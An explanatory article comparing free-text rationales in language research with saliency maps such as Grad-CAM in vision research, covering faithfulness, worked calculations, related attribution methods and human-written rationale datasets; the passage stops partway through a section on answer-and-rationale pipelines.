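# Free-Text Rationales and Saliency Maps: How Language and Vision Researchers Explain Model Decisions

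## What counts as an explanation in language and vision research

Explainable AI research tries to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Most current models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through millions or billions of learned numbers. Reading those numbers tells a person almost nothing about why a photograph got a particular label, so researchers build a separate, readable object and call it the explanation. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation loosely as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour that humans can understand. An explanation can therefore take many forms. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who build programs that handle human language, often attach a written reason to a model's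 answer, while computer vision researchers more often mark parts of the image with colour.

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The network computes a number for every label, called a class score, and outputs the label with the highest score. If a picture shows a cat next to a dog and the output is "tiger cat", the usual explanation is a heat map laid over the picture, with red over the cat's striped side and blue over the dog and the sofa. Many of the methods that draw such maps rely on a gradient, which measures how fast the class score changes as an input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, changes. For a score $s$ and an input value $x_i$, it is the partial derivative $\partial s / \partial x_i$. A saliency map is a set of importance scores over the parts of an input, whatever method produces them. Grad-CAM, a standard choice for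 image classifiers, takes the gradient with respect to the network's internal feature maps instead of the pixels.

In question answering, a model receives a question and returns an answer, sometimes chosen from a short list. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) give this example in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*: "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The answer is "have fun", because a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. A person wrote that reason, and researchers train models on thousands of such examples so that the models write similar reasons with their own answers.

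Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, define a free-text rationale as a written reason that may use words the input does not contain. The input need not be text at all. They contrast it with a highlight, which is a subset of the input words marked as the reason. In one of their examples, a model compares two sentences. In the first, a white race dog runs on a track; in the second, the dog runs around its yard. The correct label is "contradiction". A highlight can mark only words in the sentences, such as "track" and "yard", while the free-text rationale adds the missing fact that people do not usually have race tracks in their yards.

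A program computes a saliency map from the network that chose the label, while a free-text rationale is written by a model that has learned from people what a good reason looks like. Knowing how an explanation was produced doesn't tell us whether it is right about the model.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation as an account of how the model reached it. A convincing but unfaithful explanation does the most damage here because the judge has no reason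 to doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also invent a heat map to show that even a useful explanation can be unfaithful. The map highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who work with this system will do better at their task, because they will trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others. Yet the map is random by design and carries no information about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

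What such a test should measure is harder to pin down. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition, so they worked backwards from existing tests to three assumptions behind them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two identically behaving models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Its explanations should then be similar too.
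- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

Heat maps depend on the last assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse. One reason to doubt it is that in the phrase "not good", the contribution of "good" to a sentiment score depends on the word before it. Since no method is likely to satisfy such assumptions everywhere, Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to report degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input, rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

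Written reasons are especially prone to being plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that when a component learns to write explanations by imitating human ones, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Heat maps can also be wrong about which parts of the input mattered, even though they come from the network itself. If the map for "tiger cat" highlights the sofa, the classifier may rely on sofas or the method may have drawn the wrong map, and inspecting the map is not enough to tell which.

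In practice, researchers have often judged explanations only by eye. Nauta and colleagues, who call faithfulness "correctness" and plausibility "coherence", examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020. A third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked reasonable. Another 73 measured only one property, often coherence.

### Introspection and justification

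Vision researchers had already drawn a related distinction between two purposes of explanation. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) used photographs of birds to contrast introspective explanations with justifications. An introspective explanation describes how the model determined its output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation", where a filter is one of the network's learned pattern detectors. A justification describes how the visible evidence fits the output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". Hendricks and colleagues chose to generate justifications, which they thought would be useful to people without detailed knowledge of vision systems.

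How they trained their system makes clear what a justification does and does not contain. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, with five human-written sentences for each photograph. An accurate caption was not enough for their purpose. "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" describes a western grebe, but it would do just as well for a Laysan albatross. So they gave the sentence generator two goals. One pushed it towards the sentences that people had written about the same picture. The other rewarded it for giving away the species: a separate classifier read the generated sentence without the picture, and the reward was the probability that it assigned to the correct species $C$,

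$$R = p(C \mid \text{sentence}).$$

This sentence classifier identified the right species for only 22% of unseen human-written sentences, many of which fitted several species. Hendricks and colleagues still found it good enough to use in training.

Neither goal refers to how the bird classifier reached its decision. The generator also receives the predicted species as an input. Hendricks and colleagues present this as helpful because the species can help the generator identify a red eye that it might mistake for a red eyebrow from the picture alone. But the sentence may then mention a red eye because grebes have red eyes, whether or not the eye affected the classifier's decision.

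Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, extended the distinction to visual methods. They count visualisations that aim to show a network's inner reasoning as introspective, and the bird sentences as justifications. They concede that a justification may not help an engineer debug a model, but they defend justification as a problem in its own right. In their view, a system should be able to decide whether a picture shows a calico cat and also explain why someone would say it does. They call their own system a "third-person, post-hoc rationalization", like one person explaining what another person did.

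Whether an explanation is introspection or justification does not depend on whether it is a heat map or a sentence. In one system, one part answers a question about a photograph, and another part takes the photograph, question and answer and produces both a sentence and a map that highlights the evidence. The map looks like any other saliency map, but it is a justification because it comes from the explaining part, which was trained on human-written explanations. The grebe sentence about filter 2 is introspection, even though it is in words. Introspection is only an aim, so an introspective map can be unfaithful, and a justification can happen to name the real cause.

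### What a region can show and what a sentence can state

For image classification, it is usually enough to highlight the part of the image that influenced the model's decision. A viewer who sees a cat's flank outlined recognises it at once, without a written description. This works because the map keeps the pixels in place. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a ranked list of pixels would be useless.

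The same approach works for some language tasks. If a film review contains the words "extraordinarily horrendous", highlighting those two words is enough for a reader to infer the negative label. Wiegreffe and colleagues associate highlights with information extraction, where part of the input is enough to give the answer. For commonsense questions, they argue, highlights "necessarily fall short". The hamburger question doesn't include the fact that people eat with friends to enjoy themselves. The reader has to supply that knowledge, which only a free-text rationale can make explicit.

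Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested whether a human-written reason can stand in for its question. One model chose the answer from the reason and the answer options alone, while another was also given the question. On the version of the dataset with three options, the first model was right 84.8% of the time and the second 90.4%. With five options the gap was wider, with the first model right 68.6% of the time and the second 80.8%. The reason complements the question but cannot fully replace it. On the task with pairs of sentences, the gap was only one percentage point, which they attribute to instructions that told people to make their reasons self-contained.

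Free-text rationales and saliency maps also each express some things badly, as Park and colleagues showed with two of their own system's outputs. In the first, the question is whether a surfer riding a wave is leaning forward. The system answers yes, "because he is riding a wave", which is true but doesn't explain the answer. The accompanying map conveys the lean easily by marking the relevant part of the picture. In the second, the system is asked whether it is cloudy and answers no, because the sky is clear blue and there are no clouds. This is a good reason, but the map marks only some patches of sky. A viewer cannot tell from them that the sky is clear, or even whether a good map ought to have covered the whole sky.

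The difficulty behind each example is general, though two hand-picked examples cannot establish how common such cases are. A map marks a place but does not show whether its colour, texture or outline mattered, and it cannot mark the absence of something, such as clouds. A sentence can name a property or an absence, but ordinary words describe posture and shape poorly and do not fix a location by themselves. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced a vision task that tries to combine the strengths of both. Its questions cover topics such as what people in a scene want and what will happen next, and 38% are "why" or "how" questions. A model must also give a rationale for its answer, in ordinary language mixed with tags that point to particular people in the image.

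### Which field uses which form

The division of labour between the fields is loose, with exceptions on both sides. Hendricks and colleagues presented their written explanations of bird classifications at the European Conference on Computer Vision. Wiegreffe and Marasović's 2021 list of datasets of human explanations includes 27 with free-text rationales, ten of them for tasks that combine images with text. In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) trained a single model to write rationales for three visual reasoning tasks. They saw these rationales as a complement to explanations based on gradients or attention weights (the weights by which a network mixes information from different parts of its input), which they described as more widely studied.

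In language research, saliency was the dominant form of explanation for years. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, classified 50 papers from the main NLP conferences of the preceding seven years. Of these, 33 present explanations as saliency, typically as colour over the words of the input, and at most six present them in natural language. They suggest that word scores are popular because a word, unlike most of the features inside a network, already means something to a reader.

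Nauta and colleagues surveyed papers from a wider pool of twelve conferences across AI. They found that most inputs for heat-map explanations were images, while text inputs were mostly paired with textual explanations. The apparent disagreement with Danilevsky and colleagues probably comes in part from how the surveys define their categories. Nauta and colleagues reserve "heat map" for maps with at least two dimensions. They count a row of scores over the words of a sentence as "feature importance", the most common type in their collection at 27% of papers, and a plain selection of words as "localization". Danilevsky and colleagues would call a coloured sentence saliency. The search method matters too, since Nauta and colleagues collected only papers with some form of "explain" or "interpret" in the title and so missed papers that named a specific technique instead. Together, the two surveys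 suggest that up to 2020, researchers in both fields mostly scored parts of the input, and that free text was a minority form used more often with language than with images.

Large language models then changed the mix of explanations in NLP. *CAVE* (2024), a paper on explaining judgements about who wrote a text, describes how researchers first extracted words from the input, then trained models on human-written rationales, and later prompted large models to produce a reason. The counts by Danilevsky and colleagues predate this last step, so they offer little evidence about current practice.

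Vision research has moved less, judging by recent counts. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed work from January 2020 to January 2024 on models that combine several kinds of input. Many of these models handle language as well as images, but attention-based techniques were still the most common way to explain an output. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap* reports that 163 of the 305 publications that explained a model after the fact used visual methods such as saliency maps and activation overlays, and that text explanations were uncommon. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers experiments with users. Of the 68 studies that showed explanations in a single format, 58 used visuals and ten used text. This is weaker evidence about vision research than the cancer figures, because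 the count does not separate images from other medical data and its "visual" category includes more than heat maps.

Combinations of the two forms are also common. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a review, found that heat maps were the most frequent visualisation and that designers often set text beside them. Some researchers now use a language model to write that text. *LLEXICORP* (2025) describes a pipeline that produces written explanations of an image classifier's predictions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw heat maps and other plots with or without explanatory text from a vision-language model. They rated their understanding of every type of plot higher when it came with the text. The gain was largest for the one scenario with image data (0.53 on the study's measure) and smallest for the one with text data (0.19), although the difference between data types was not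 statistically significant. Because these ratings measure perceived understanding, they are evidence about plausibility; people can feel that they understand a heat map better even when it is wrong about the model.

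## How a saliency map is computed, with Grad-CAM as the example

A heat map can misrepresent a model because the program that draws it simplifies what happened inside the network. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a good example because its whole calculation fits in two formulas. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional neural networks, then the standard kind of image classifier.

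### Convolutional feature maps

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter is a grid of learned numbers that responds to some visual pattern, and the strengths of its responses at every position form a grid called a feature map. Filters in the first layer respond to simple patterns such as edges. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so they can respond to larger patterns, such as an ear. A high number in the top left of an "ear" map would mean the network detected something ear-like in that part of the image, although real filters are seldom so easy to name.

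Feature maps usually get smaller as the network gets deeper. In VGG-16, a classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues often used, the maps of the last convolutional layer have 14 × 14 cells for an image 224 pixels wide and high. Each cell lines up with a block of 16 × 16 pixels, though it also responds to a wider area around that block. The fully connected layers that follow combine all positions and lose the layout of the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues compute their heat map at the last convolutional layer because its features are the most abstract ones that still have a position. When they used earlier layers, the heat maps got progressively worse at locating the cat.

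### The calculation

The user first chooses a class $c$, such as "tiger cat", and takes its score $y^c$ before the softmax, the final step that turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of "tiger cat" can rise just because the score for "boxer" (the dog) falls, so the gradient of that probability would mix evidence for the cat with evidence against the dog. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the same reason for using raw scores in the related task of generating an image that a network rates highly for a class.

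The program then computes the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is positive if a slightly stronger response in that cell would raise the class score. Averaging these gradients over all $Z$ cells of a map gives the map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

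Finally, the program multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right).$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The program enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1 and lays it over the image as colour.

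Suppose that a tiny network has only two feature maps, with two rows and two columns each:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose also that the averaged gradients are 0.3 for the first map and −0.1 for the second. The pattern in the first map counts towards "tiger cat", and the pattern in the second counts against it. The weighted sum is

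$$0.3A^1 - 0.1A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & -0.3 \\ -0.1 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and setting the negatives to zero leaves

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After rescaling, the bottom-right quarter of the picture gets the strongest colour and the top-left quarter gets half that value. The smooth blobs in published heat maps come from enlarging such a grid by interpolation, so their soft edges are not measurements. Thin objects can disappear, which Selvaraju and colleagues suggest is why their maps missed some bicycles.

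### What the calculation discards

Averaging the gradients discards their positions. In the example, the first map's weight of 0.3 could come from a gradient of 0.3 in all four cells, or from a gradient of 1.2 in the top-left cell and zero in the other three. In the latter case, if the network ends in one fully connected layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the cells, with the gradients as weights. The first map's response of 2 in the bottom right adds nothing to the score, and the second map is empty there. Grad-CAM still gives that cell 0.6, the highest value in its saliency map, although all the positive evidence was in the top left.

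Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding the maps together. In the example, it would give 1.2 in the top left and, after negative values are set to zero, 0 elsewhere. For networks that end in one fully connected layer, they proved that HiResCAM highlights exactly the locations that raised the class score. The proof doesn't cover networks with several such layers, such as VGG-16.

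Grad-CAM's blurring can make a map look better or worse than the model's behavior warrants. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps, each pair made from the same network, image and class. For most of the 20 object classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight larger, smoother and better focused on the object. In their chest scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a model had used the heart and the body wall to detect lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

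Setting negatives to zero discards evidence against the class. The top-right cell of the example had a value of −0.3, but on the final map it looks the same as a cell where the network found nothing. Selvaraju and colleagues kept only positive values because negative regions probably belong to other classes, and without this step their maps located labelled objects much less accurately. That is a good reason if the aim is to find the cat, but a weaker one if the aim is to account for the score. They also offer a way to see the missing half. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives weights of −0.3 and 0.1, and the map becomes

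$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

They call this a counterfactual explanation: removing what it highlights should make the model more confident in the chosen class.

Rescaling removes the absolute size of the values, so a viewer cannot tell from the colours how strongly the model favoured the class. Selvaraju and colleagues added imperceptible noise to the picture of the cat and the dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "tiger cat" fell from 0.1 to less than one in a quadrillion, yet the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They present this result as robustness to noise, but it also means that a map can look convincing for a class to which the model gives almost no probability.

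### Explaining an answer instead of a label

In the two formulas, $y^c$ can be any output that is differentiable, meaning it has a gradient with respect to the feature maps. It need not be the score of an image label. For a program that writes captions, Selvaraju and colleagues used the logarithm of the caption's probability. When one caption mentioned a man and a pizza, the map highlighted both but not a nearby woman whom the caption didn't mention.

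Grad-CAM also works on a model that answers questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. For the question "What color is the firehydrant?", Grad-CAM produced a separate map for each of three answers. The map for "red" covers the red lower part of the hydrant, the map for "yellow" covers its yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant. The user picks which answer to explain, and it need not be the one the model gave. Each map shows where the evidence for one answer is, but no single map explains why the model chose one answer over the others.

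### Related methods and what they count as importance

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed for networks with a particular ending. Such a network reduces each of its last feature maps to a single number by adding up or averaging its cells, and then computes each class score as a weighted sum of those numbers. If $w_k^c$ is the weight of map $k$ for class $c$, swapping the order of the sums gives

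$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} \right).$$

The expression in brackets is the CAM value of one cell, so importance here means that cell's share of the class score, and the shares add up to the score exactly. To use CAM on networks that ended differently, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Grad-CAM works without retraining. On a network that already has the ending CAM requires, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so averaging loses nothing and the two methods produce the same saliency map, apart from scale and Grad-CAM's zeroing of negative values. Draelos and Carin note that popular designs such as ResNet and DenseNet have this ending. Whether their objection to Grad-CAM applies therefore depends on the network.

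Plain input gradients are computed all the way back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues take the gradient of the class score with respect to each of a pixel's three colour values and keep the largest absolute value. A pixel counts as important if a tiny change to it would raise or lower the score a lot. The justification is that the score is approximately linear close to the given image, with the gradient as its slope. The gradient is therefore of little use for predicting the effect of larger changes, such as removing the cat. The maps are detailed but noisy, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that pixel-level gradient maps for different classes in the same picture look nearly identical.

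Guided Grad-CAM combines pixel-level detail with Grad-CAM's sensitivity to the class. The detail comes from guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*. Guided backpropagation passes a gradient back through a ReLU only if both the gradient and the ReLU's output are positive. Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the result, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged Grad-CAM map. For "tiger cat", the product shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and suppresses the dog. A pixel has a high value if its guided gradient is large and it lies in a region that Grad-CAM marks, but that value doesn't correspond to any definite change in the class score. Some of the detail may come from the input image rather than the model's decision, since Draelos and Carin cite research showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs that image.

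Integrated gradients address a different weakness of plain gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives the input no credit for an output that it has clearly raised. Their remedy is to choose a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

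$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, dt,$$

where $F$ is the network's output. In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in output. Importance here means a share of the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline, and the shares always add up to that difference. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. The choice of baseline matters: with a black image as the baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph always gets zero, even if the model relies on the darkness of a pupil. The path matters too. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with a different route. Since the shares add up correctly on any smooth route, that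 property cannot settle which route is best.

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of an image, ran the network again and measured the change in its output. Repeating this across the image produces a map of how far the score falls when each patch is covered. The map depends on the patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Occlusion is also slow, because every position requires another run. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues compared 13 methods in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) and measured an average of 11 seconds per occlusion map, against 27 milliseconds for Grad-CAM. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a photograph with a patch missing can be unlike anything in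 the training data, so the score may drop because the picture looks strange rather than because the hidden part mattered.

These methods can produce different heat maps for the same decision without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Whether the maps are faithful is a separate question. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3. The gradient is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, because increasing the 3 slightly doesn't change the output. Replacing either input with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so an occlusion-style test finds them equally important. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assign all the credit to the first input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example, note that another established method, Shapley-Shubik, splits the credit equally, and they concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

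### Vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. They cut the image into square patches and represent each patch as a token, which is a list of numbers. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes 196 patch tokens. The standard design adds a class token, which doesn't represent any particular part of the image. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token take in information from all the others. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token.

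To apply Grad-CAM, a program has to rebuild something like a feature map. It sets the class token aside and arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14 × 14 grid, in the order of the patches. The first number of every token then forms one map, the second number forms another, and so on. If $A_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number of patch token $i$, and there are $N$ patches, the formulas become

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ik}}, \qquad L_i^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ik} \right).$$

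The layer must now be chosen more carefully, because after the last attention step the patch tokens can no longer influence the class token, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. Nishankar and colleagues therefore use the tokens at the start of the last block, before its attention step. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes a version that uses the output of the last block's final linear layer. That layer comes after the attention step, so the map would be blank in the standard design. This version can work only if the classifier also uses the patch tokens, for instance by averaging them.

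Even with a suitable layer, the grid is less trustworthy than in a convolutional network. Attention has mixed information from the whole image into every token, so a high value at one patch doesn't guarantee that the pixels there mattered. Some newer transformers keep a spatial grid to the end and have no class token, so they don't need the rearrangement, but Grad-CAM doesn't always work on them either. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps scattered into the corners and the background on two versions of EfficientViT, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation.

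Applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer requires choosing a layer, a quantity within that layer, and whether to take the weights from the gradients of the patch tokens or of the class token. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, catalogued these choices and counted well over 100 plausible maps for one standard model. For a photograph of a terrier that the model classified correctly, some maps concentrated on the dog, others marked its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. They then read 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and only 26 justified the adaptation or cited earlier work that had made it. A reader who knows only that a paper "used Grad-CAM" on a transformer can't tell which of the possible maps it shows, or whether someone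 chose that map because it looked convincing.

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, add another choice. In some of them, each word token draws information from the image patches through cross-attention, which produces a table of weights with one row per word and one column per patch. Wall and colleagues show how to apply Grad-CAM's weighting to this table to get a separate map for each word. In their example, both the word and the layer strongly affected which region the map highlighted. The outputs after cross-attention have one entry per word and none per patch, so a program cannot turn them back into a picture.

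### Searching for a minimal set of units

All the methods so far score every part of the image or network. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a small set of internal units that is enough to keep the model's decision. A unit is a feature map in a convolutional network or a patch token in a transformer. The program sets the values of some units to zero and checks whether the top label stays the same. It aims for a set that is sufficient, meaning that the label stays the same when all other units are zeroed, and "1-minimal", meaning that the label changes if any single unit in the set is zeroed as well.

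Trying every combination would take far too long, so Khadka and colleagues borrow delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program down to the part that causes the crash. They illustrate it with eight units, of which only units 2 and 4 are necessary:

1. The program splits the units into two halves. Switching off units 1 to 4 changes the label, but switching off units 5 to 8 does not, so it discards units 5 to 8.
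2. It splits the remaining four into pairs. Each pair contains a necessary unit, so it can discard neither.
3. It tries smaller groups, down to single units, and finds that it can discard unit 1 and then unit 3.
4. Switching off either of the remaining units changes the label, so the program stops with units 2 and 4.

To draw the map, the program switches off each surviving unit $i$ in turn and records the drop $\delta_i$ in the score of the predicted class. The unit's weight is its share of the total drop, $w_i = \delta_i / \sum_j \delta_j$. The program then takes the weighted sum of the surviving units and enlarges it to the size of the image, much as Grad-CAM does. In a transformer, the program switches off patch tokens just before the last block and always keeps the class token.

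Importance in DD-CAM means belonging to a set that is sufficient for the label. This describes the decision more directly than Grad-CAM's averaged slopes do. However, the same image may have several 1-minimal sets, and the program reports only one, which may not be the smallest. A viewer could easily mistake the highlighted region for the only evidence the model had. The set also preserves only the winning label, so the model's confidence may change a great deal.

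A shortcut in the method weakens its guarantee further. For networks in which each feature map adds independently to the class scores, such as ResNet-50, Khadka and colleagues test every map only once and state that the result is still 1-minimal. This can fail because the label depends on a comparison between scores. Suppose that three maps contribute +1, +1.5 and −2 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival, for a lead of 0.5. Switching off either the first or the second map would reverse the lead, so the program keeps both. It then discards the third. Either of the two remaining maps would now be enough to keep the label, so the result is not 1-minimal.

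DD-CAM's search takes 1.5 to 2 seconds per image, compared with a few hundredths of a second for Grad-CAM, but DD-CAM came first in 15 of 18 comparisons with other CAM methods on scores meant to measure faithfulness. Most of these scores depend on how the model's confidence changes when parts of the image are removed.

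## How a free-text rationale is produced

Models have usually needed examples to learn to write free-text rationales, whereas a program can draw a saliency map for a network without any. Until language models became good enough to write rationales on request, researchers paid people to write thousands of them and trained models on the results. The instructions given to these writers therefore shaped what the models wrote.

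### Rationales written by people

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added rationales to an existing dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The dataset is for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether the first sentence implies the second ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, received both sentences and the correct label. They highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote a rationale using those words. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The worker wrote: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

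Camburu and colleagues wanted rationales that made sense on their own. They preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to simply saying that the people might be men. They collected one rationale for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. In a graded sample of 1,000, they found errors in 20% of the rationales for entailment, 7% for neutral and 9% for contradiction. Entailment is hard to explain when the second sentence nearly repeats the first. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2022) reprints an example in which the first sentence describes men in green hats attending a gay pride festival, the second describes men attending a festival, and the rationale is "The men are attending the festival."

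Many workers also used formulas such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]". Camburu and colleagues had 11% of the rationales rewritten for this reason, but Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the final ones still largely follow 28 templates, each tied to one label. The training set for *NILE* (2020), a later system that explains inference labels, excludes every rationale that contains the whole of either sentence, which reduces the number of examples from about 549,000 to 532,000.

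The hamburger question comes from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, and its rationale comes from CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations). Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected CoS-E for *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. Version 1.0 covers 8,560 questions with three options each, and version 1.11 covers 10,962 questions with five. Workers saw the question, the options and the correct answer, and had to highlight at least one word of the question and write at least four words in reply to "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" One question asked why nobody could understand a drunk man, and the correct answer was "slurred speech". One worker wrote, "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking."

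Only one worker explained each question, and the automatic checks missed many nonsensical rationales, especially in v1.11. The rationale "rivers flow trough valleys" appears with 529 questions, and Wiegreffe and Marasović think one person probably wrote them all. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked five raters whether each of 100 human-written rationales supported its answer. A majority accepted 16% of those from CoS-E, compared with 78% of those from e-SNLI. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted all 1,221 rationales in the v1.11 development set and found that 88% added no background knowledge. About half of those just gave away the answer, as in "discount shop retail shop" for a question about where to find a cheap book.

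ECQA was an attempt to improve on CoS-E's rationales for the same 10,962 questions. In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021) hired an annotation firm whose staff listed facts supporting the correct answer and facts against each wrong one, then combined them into a paragraph. For the question "Where is a frisbee in play likely to be?", the correct option is "air". The CoS-E rationale is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA rationale explains that a frisbee is a disc made for skimming through the air, that it can be outside or in a park at any time, and that it ends up on a roof or in a tree only after play. ECQA rationales average 50 words, against seven in CoS-E, and judges who compared the two on 100 questions preferred ECQA overall 92% of the time. However, Sun and colleagues found that every ECQA rationale discusses the correct option first, so a model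 can identify the answer from the sentence order.

In all three datasets, people explained an answer that the dataset already marked as correct, rather than a model's answer or one they had reached themselves. The datasets are therefore collections of arguments that an answer is right, and a model trained on them learns to write such arguments. Tan doubts that asking people to explain their own answers would fully solve the problem, because psychologists have found that people can often make a judgement without being able to explain it, and that their reports of their own thinking can be badly wrong.

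### Whether the answer or the rationale comes first

A system that produces an answer $y$ and a rationale $e$ for an input $x$ can be set up in several ways, which differ in what each part of the system receives. One CoS-E question illustrates the differences. A man is getting ready for a long hike, and the question is what he put the food in. The choices are "recycling center", "house" and "backpack".

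In a pipeline, one model writes a rationale from the question and options, and a second model chooses an answer from the rationale and options alone:

$$p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid e).$$

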